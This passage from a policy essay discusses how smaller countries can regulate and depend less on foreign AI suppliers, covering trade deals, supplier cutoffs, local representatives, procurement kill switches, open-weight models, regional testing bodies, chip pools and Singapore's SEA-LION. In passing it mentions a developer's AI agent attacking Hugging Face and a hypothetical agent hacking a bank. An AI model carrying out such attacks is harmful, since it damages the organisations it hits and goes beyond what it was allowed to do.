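The United States has also used trade deals in Asia to settle digital disputes in advance. In an agreement signed in October 2025, Malaysia promised not to impose digital services taxes on American companies or make American social media and cloud companies pay into a domestic fund. It also accepted limits on demanding source code as a condition of doing business, which could make evidence harder to get. Cambodia made a similar promise on taxes. Under a July 2025 framework, Indonesia agreed to make it easier to transfer personal data to the United States.

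These clauses did not stop Malaysia from blocking Grok less than three months later. But sexual images of children may be an exceptional case, because few governments would want to defend a company over them. Malaysia might hesitate longer before blocking an American hiring tool for discrimination.

American diplomats have argued against a wider range of local rules. In a cable dated July 16, 2026, the State Department told them to oppose "digital sovereignty" measures, The Jerusalem Post reported. The department's definition included requirements to keep data or operations in the country, fees for using networks, and local rules on content moderation. Foreign ministries that hear these objections have little way of knowing which ones the United States would back with tariffs.

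### When a supplier cuts off its customer

A supplier can also withdraw service because of a law that the customer's country did not pass. In July 2025, the European Union sanctioned Nayara Energy, an Indian oil refiner in which Russia's Rosneft owns about 49%. Microsoft responded a few days later by suspending the email and Teams messaging services that Nayara had paid for. Microsoft is an American company, and India had not joined the sanctions.

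Nayara sued in the Delhi High Court on July 28, and Microsoft restored the services within days, before the court ruled. India had some leverage because it is a large market where Microsoft has offices, staff and customers. The lawsuit may have sped up the restoration, though Microsoft could also have concluded that the sanctions did not require the suspension. The services were ordinary office software, but a supplier could withdraw an AI model in the same way, and an Indian refiner might not be able to replace it as quickly as its email.

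Anthropic's own government brought about the suspension of Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June 2026. The Commerce Department relied partly on a rule about military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia, but applied the restriction to everyone abroad. This was unprecedented, according to the law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026).

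The order also treated remote access to a model as an export. In advisory opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, the department had said that using software over the cloud was not an export, and companies had relied on that advice. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada challenged the order in an American court, arguing that it exceeded the government's authority. A hospital in Accra would have found such a challenge much harder and more expensive to bring. The government lifted the restrictions on June 30, after 18 days, according to Global Trade Alert's *U.S. Administration suspends foreign access to Anthropic’s Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026).

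Rich countries were alarmed too. IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, reported that Bruno Retailleau, a French presidential candidate, said a country dependent on others for technology "can be unplugged overnight". In its cable, the State Department rejected talk of an American "kill switch" and described the June measures as narrow pauses and testing requirements. But the suspension showed that the United States was willing to cut off allies, so regulators who saw this will expect more retaliation than before.

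### Local representatives and conditions of sale

Governments can make a foreign company easier to reach by requiring it to appoint a local representative. South Korea's AI Basic Act requires this of foreign AI companies that have no address in the country and pass one of several thresholds, including total annual revenue of 1 trillion won (about $700 million), AI revenue of 10 billion won, or an average of a million daily users in South Korea. If the representative breaks the rules for the role, the law treats it as a breach by the company.

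A local representative gives the regulator someone to serve with orders and ask for documents. This makes it easier to establish jurisdiction and get evidence, but helps less with collecting fines, because the representative may be a law firm that holds none of the company's money. South Korea's fines are too small to matter to a large developer, which would comply mainly to keep good relations with an important market. South Korea's user threshold would be useless in a country as small as Barbados. A small state would need a lower one, and some companies might then decide not to sell there.

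Companies also have a serious objection to these laws, which is that police can arrest the representative. X gave this reason for closing its Brazilian office. In a country that jails critics, an official could threaten the representative with arrest to make a developer reveal who had asked a chatbot about the president. Limiting the representative's liability to fines would reduce this danger while keeping the local address.

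A regulator can also order local companies to act. Indonesia and Malaysia blocked Grok without Musk's cooperation, and Ofcom's power over payment companies and advertisers works the same way. An importing country could similarly tell its banks to stop processing subscription payments for a banned product. However, such orders can only take a product away, not make its developer fix a translation or strengthen a safeguard.

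Government contracts offer a better way to get faults fixed. A health ministry that buys a chatbot can refuse to pay until it sees results from tests in local languages. It can also require the supplier to report serious failures, keep records that auditors can inspect, and settle disputes in a local court. None of this needs a new AI law or a ruling that the country has jurisdiction, because the supplier has agreed to the terms. But a small ministry may still have to accept the supplier's standard contract, and the contract doesn't protect people who use the free version of the same chatbot at home.

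At the Bridgetown summit on November 23, 2026, an interviewer asked Barbados's prime minister, Mia Mottley, whether her government should have a "kill switch" to cut off access to a developer's models, and whether the developer should pay if one of its agents hacked a bank in Barbados. She said yes, and wanted the cut-off to be "a condition of the sale", allAfrica reported. Mottley wants the buyer to be able to turn off a model that has become dangerous. European politicians fear a different kill switch, one that would let Washington turn off a model they need.

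Her demand seems realistic for services the government buys. The contract could specify who may order a shutdown, how many minutes the supplier has to carry it out, and who pays for the interruption. It could also require a backup, since switching off a hospital's only triage system might cause more harm than the fault.

A contract would help much less in the case of the hacked bank. The agent might belong to a customer in another country, or to the developer itself, as in the attack on Hugging Face. Barbados would then have no sale to attach a condition to, and blocking the developer's service at home would not stop an attack from abroad. It would instead need an agreement with the developer's government or a liability law that a foreign court would respect.

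Contracts also give limited protection against losing a service. A buyer can ask for 90 days' notice before a supplier withdraws a model, but suppliers usually reserve the right to obey their own country's law. A notice clause would probably not have kept Fable 5 running in June. Buyers would benefit more from a clause requiring the supplier to hand over their data in a form that works with another model.

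### Open-weight models

A government that runs an open-weight model on its own machines avoids the risk of being cut off, because EU sanctions and US export orders cannot disable a copy it has already downloaded.

The same independence makes enforcement harder. When Grok produced illegal images, Malaysia could write to X and xAI because they ran the service and could change it for every user at once. If someone produces the same images with an open-weight model on a home computer, the developer has no such control. A regulator could order a hosting site to remove the model file, but other people would already have copies. The bargaining model does not apply here, since the developer may earn no money in the country and could not comply anyway.

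Regulators can still control some uses of open-weight models. If a local bank uses one for credit scoring, the regulator can order the bank to test it, correct it or stop using it. In some ways this is easier than regulating a foreign API provider, because the bank holds the records and has a local address, and the regulator can inspect the machine that runs the model. But the bank then becomes responsible for safeguards that it may not know how to build. When the user is an anonymous person running the model on a laptop, the government has to find that person and can rely only on ordinary police work.

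## Shared testing, computing and local models

Rules and contracts are more useful to a regulator that can check a supplier's claims, but few importing countries can do this alone. The UN's scientific panel warned in July 2026 that poorer nations might be unable to build, inspect or audit the systems they depend on (The Next Web, 2026). Most proposed remedies either split the cost among several countries or start from a model that someone else has paid to train. The costs in this table are rough estimates.

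| Remedy | Likely cost | Dependence it reduces | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regional testing body | A few million dollars a year | Foreign evidence about safety | Developers can refuse early access to models |
| Shared pool of 1,000 chips | $30 million, plus the building and power | Foreign cloud services | The chips are still imported |
| Local language model | Under $1 million to tens of millions | Foreign control of access and language support | Usually starts from a foreign model |
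| Incident response team | About $500,000 a year | Foreign help after an attack | Acts mostly after the damage has begun |

### An African safety institute

Orembo doubts that each of Africa's 54 countries could build its own testing institute and proposes a regional one that would work through the African Union (AU). The institute would pool the few available experts and build on the AU's data policy framework and AI strategy. Civil society groups would take part because they often see harm before it appears in official reports.

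Orembo does not estimate what the institute would cost. If each of the AU's 55 members paid $100,000 a year, the institute would have $5.5 million, or about 6% of what Britain's AI Security Institute gets. That might pay for a few dozen specialists and translators, but not for much computing power as well.

The access the institute needs depends on what it wants to test. Anyone who pays for a chatbot can check whether it gives safe medical answers in Hausa, and anyone can download an open-weight model. But to influence a release, the institute would need the model before launch. Measuring dangerous abilities may also require a version with some safeguards switched off, because a refusal can hide what the model can do.

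A developer that voluntarily gives existing institutes this access might not offer it to a new one that hasn't shown it can keep a model secure. An African institute could therefore start by testing released models under local conditions, which would also make it less likely to repeat work done in London.

Covering many languages would take up much of the budget. Chenai Chair, director of the Masakhane African Language Hub, said at a session summarised by Digital Watch that Africa has more than 2,000 documented languages and that the hub is working on 50 of them. Translating test questions word for word is not enough. Rachel Sibande of the Gates Foundation gave the example of a pregnant woman whose waters have broken. In some local languages the phrase for this literally means "thrown away water", so a chatbot could miss an emergency.

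Some risks come from local social conditions rather than translation. Chair warned that a farming tool with a male voice could increase violence against women in places with high gender inequality. A tester would probably need to know the households that use the tool to think of checking for this risk.

Africa already has some institutions to build on. Digital Watch's *Panel Discussion AI & Cybersecurity* lists 14 countries that had nominated institutions to an AI capacity-building network, including six in Africa (Ethiopia, Guinea, Kenya, Rwanda, Senegal and South Africa). This appears to be the UN-supported network that, according to EconoTimes' *UN chief calls for global oversight of artificial intelligence* (2026), had 27 centres in five regions by November. Testers could work at these centres, although centres that train civil servants are not yet laboratories.

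### The Global South research network

The Global South Network for Trustworthy AI, a group of research organisations, launched in New Delhi in February 2026. Its founders include Digital Futures Lab, ITS Rio in Brazil and a center at the Indian Institute of Technology Madras. They did not need a treaty to begin, but they have no power to demand anything from a developer. Urvashi Aneja, who founded Digital Futures Lab, argued that many countries are unlikely to have their own safety institutes soon, and that independent groups close to users can find risks that laboratories miss.

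Besides its tests in several languages and its study of AI tools for doctors, the network planned to classify gender-related harms so that people could report incidents consistently. It also planned to develop better ways to evaluate AI, starting with its effects on jobs.

Its planned advice for government buyers could have the most direct effect on suppliers, because buyers can require tests in their contracts. Aneja called procurement an important way to shape the market.

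The network will probably struggle to find enough money and staff. Microsoft's Natasha Crampton said at the launch that careful, community-led tests are difficult to extend to thousands of languages, and that evaluation has to be continuous. A test from two years ago is little help in assessing a model released last month. Companies such as Microsoft offered infrastructure and data. The network could use this help, but it may then have to evaluate its supporters' products.

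Balaraman Ravindran, who heads the Madras center, pointed out that several AI safety networks were starting at the same time, in Africa, in China and through the UN. If three of them translate the same questions into Swahili, they will have fewer people left to translate them into Tigrinya. Ravindran wanted the networks to coordinate and to concentrate on problems that take more than one country to solve.

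The network gave itself about a year for its five projects, so February 2027 would be a fair time to judge it.

### The Bridgetown summit

The most recent attempt to organise shared remedies was the Special Summit on AI Safety, which Barbados and the UN hosted in Bridgetown on November 23, 2026. *古特雷斯呼吁建立人工智能风险管理多边框架* (谭, 2026) reports that more than 250 people from governments, companies, safety institutes, universities and civil society took part. The organisers did not plan a negotiated outcome and left military uses of AI off the agenda.

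The summit issued the Bridgetown Call to Action on AI Safety for Humanity, which urges governments, companies, financial institutions and foundations to invest more in AI capacity in the Global South, according to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026). The call does not commit them to provide this funding.

Participants wanted controls on frontier models as well as capacity. Mia Mottley said they had urged support for an international initiative to keep those models under human control. Finland's minister, Lulu Ranne, said the summit had heeded the Call for Control that her president launched in September, according to Telecompaper's *UN Special Summit on AI Safety*.

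António Guterres asked UN members to develop a multilateral framework for managing AI risk "within the next year", with independent oversight, according to Grenada Chronicle's *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year* (2026). allAfrica reported that it would include shared safety measures, common approaches to testing, basic transparency, and help for countries that cannot put these into practice alone. Gill, the UN technology envoy, had told reporters that countries could use the framework to build their own safety systems, and that "it's not a treaty, it's not regulation".

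Common test methods would be useful even without legal force. If one laboratory counted any harmful detail in a chatbot's answer as a failure and another counted only complete instructions, a ministry in Accra could not compare their results. With shared definitions, it could use a test from Singapore and spend its own money on testing the languages Singapore left out. Guterres also wanted countries to share information about serious incidents and near misses, which could warn a hospital about a fault before it occurred there.

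A framework takes little effort to write, but it could easily have no effect. The Next Web reported that the UN panel found more than 40 AI governance frameworks and ethical guidelines, and that their effectiveness had rarely been tested. Guterres also leaves office at the end of December, so his successor, whom the UN had not chosen at the time of the summit, will be responsible for the one-year deadline.

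Guterres has proposed a Global Fund for AI Capacity-Building. Its $3 billion figure is a target rather than committed money. At the closing press conference he said that the General Assembly had proposed the fund, but Verum Signal's *UN Secretary-General Guterres Press Conference* (2026) found that he had proposed it to the Assembly himself. A proposal from the Assembly would have shown some support from the governments that might pay for the fund.

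Even the full amount would be less than Brazil's national AI plan, which had a budget of about $4 billion. Mottley cited the UN's loss and damage fund, which helps countries after climate disasters, as a recent example of how international funds can fall short. The fund set aside $20 million for Nepal's floods in August 2026, less than 1% of the estimated cost of recovery, although Nepal had also secured another $20 million from it. An AI fund could do more with a small sum, since training ten testers is much cheaper than rebuilding after a flood.

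Heads of government in CARICOM, the Caribbean regional bloc, have also taken a smaller step by agreeing to set up a commission to advise on a common approach to AI. A commission costs little, and it could help Barbados and its neighbours ask suppliers for the same contract terms.

### Regional chip pools

Participants in Bridgetown also proposed shared regional pools of graphics processing units (GPUs), the chips that do most AI computing. Governments, businesses and philanthropies would work together to give countries a basic level of computing power.

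A thousand advanced chips, at roughly $30,000 each, would cost about $30 million, excluding the building and electricity. Few small states could keep that many in use all year, but a group of them could share the chips. A university in one country might adapt a model in March, and a regulator in another might run tests in April.

A shared computing pool would reduce dependence on foreign cloud companies but not on foreign chips. If the United States stopped the pool from buying more, its members could use the installed chips only until they broke or became too slow to be worth the electricity.

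The members could also come to depend on the country that hosts the pool. During a crisis, its government might put its own users first, so the agreement would have to settle in advance who gets the chips. In the Caribbean, a single hurricane could cut off every member, which is a reason to split the machines between two islands even though it costs more.

### Adapting open models

A country can do useful work with far less computing power than a frontier developer uses. The day before the summit, the UN panel published a brief describing several routes to AI capacity. Countries can use existing systems, run or adapt open models, or build their own, according to Xinhua's *Frontier models not only route to AI capacity* (2026). The panel thinks the choice should depend on the problem, the available resources and national priorities. A farming ministry that wants to recognise crop diseases from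 photographs may need only a small system built for that task.

The panel found that countries can adapt open language models at modest cost, using rented computing power and carefully chosen local data. It considers data the most reusable of these resources, although data currently attracts the least investment. Chips become outdated and better models replace old ones, but a checked collection of medical conversations in Kinyarwanda can help train or test each new model.

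The brief pairs this advice with a warning that frontier models need effective safeguards before and during deployment. Adapted open models need them too.

### SEA-LION, a model for Southeast Asia

Singapore's SEA-LION is a local language model that remains partly foreign. In December 2023, Singapore announced a two-year programme worth S$70 million (about US$52 million) to develop language models for the region. SEA-LION cost less than that, because the programme also paid for other models and for training researchers.

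AI Singapore, the national programme that develops SEA-LION, trained the model's first versions from scratch in 11 languages, including Indonesian, Thai, Khmer and Burmese. It estimated that Southeast Asian languages made up 13% of the training text, compared with 0.5% for Meta's Llama 2. The larger version had seven billion parameters, which was small even then. Training took 22 days on 256 Nvidia chips in Amazon's cloud. At an assumed price of $2 per chip per hour, that comes to about $270,000, so most of the cost of such a project probably goes to people, data and failed attempts.

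In 2024, AI Singapore switched to taking open-weight models from foreign companies and training them further on regional text. It used Meta's Llama and Google's Gemma, and in November 2025 it released a version built on Alibaba's Qwen. That version ranked first among open models with fewer than 200 billion parameters on a test of Southeast Asian languages. AI Singapore runs the test, so the result is weaker evidence than one from an independent test.

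Alibaba trained the original Qwen model on about 36 trillion tokens (words or parts of words), and AI Singapore added just over 100 billion, or about 0.3% as many. A small amount of well-chosen text can evidently improve a model's performance in regional languages a good deal. But most of the model's knowledge, and perhaps some of what it leaves out about Chinese politics, still comes from Alibaba's training.

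Two Indonesian companies, GoTo and Indosat, built their own model, Sahabat-AI, on a version of Singapore's SEA-LION. That version was built on Gemma, an American model, so an Indonesian customer using a local model may also be relying on Singaporean and American ones.

This still gives the region some independence. AI Singapore has used base models from three companies in two countries, so none of them can end the project alone. But if the leading companies stopped releasing open weights, SEA-LION could keep its present abilities but would fall further behind each year.

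Local models' language ability has also improved faster than their safety. AI Singapore has warned that its released models "have not been aligned for safety" and that developers should align them themselves. A bank in Jakarta may have the staff for that, but a small clinic in Laos probably does not.

Poorer countries might not need Singapore's budget to build a local model. Chile's national AI center released Latam-GPT in February 2026 after spending about $550,000 to develop it. The center started from a Llama model and used Amazon's cloud.

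### Attacks from elsewhere

Local models can improve language support and give a country more control over its services, but they do not protect it from attacks made with someone else's model. If a criminal abroad uses a frontier model to find a flaw in an Indonesian hospital's computers, it makes no difference whether the hospital's chatbot runs on SEA-LION or GPT. The panel's brief suggests that countries can sidestep many AI risks through local systems, which is true of the risks of using a foreign model, such as losing access to it, but much less true of cyberattacks and pathogens.

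A local model might help a little with defence, for instance by recognising scam messages in Khmer. It is unlikely to find the flaws that a frontier model can, because it is smaller and its developers trained it for other work. The hospital would get more protection from software updates, backups and people who know what to do during an attack.

Many countries lack incident response teams, which find out how an attacker got in, disconnect the affected machines, help restore them from backups and warn other organisations that have the same weakness. In Global Issues, Gill cited World Development Report 2026 figures of 500 teams in high-income countries and six in low-income countries, which works out to roughly six teams for each high-income country and one for every four low-income countries.

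The two figures leave out middle-income countries, which include most of the importers that have published AI strategies, such as Kenya, India and Brazil. They also give a team of three the same weight as a team of 50. But the gap is so large that a better measure would probably not close it.

It would be cheap to reduce. If a team of ten costs $500,000 a year, including equipment, all of the roughly 25 low-income countries could have one for $12.5 million a year in total, or about 0.4% of the Global Fund's target. Keeping the staff might be harder than paying for the first year, since people with these skills can often earn more in a bank or abroad. Neighbouring countries could share a team, but each would still need someone in the country who can go to a hospital and unplug a machine.

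A response team would also give foreign agencies someone to call. A developer that finds a flaw in widely used software can warn the affected countries privately before attackers learn of it, but only if the developer knows whom to contact and trusts them to keep the details secret.

None of this would stop an AI-designed pathogen. A country could prepare with disease monitoring and stocks of medicine, but it would still depend on safeguards in models it does not control. This danger gives Barbados and Singapore the same reason to support limits on frontier developers, even though only Singapore has its own language model.
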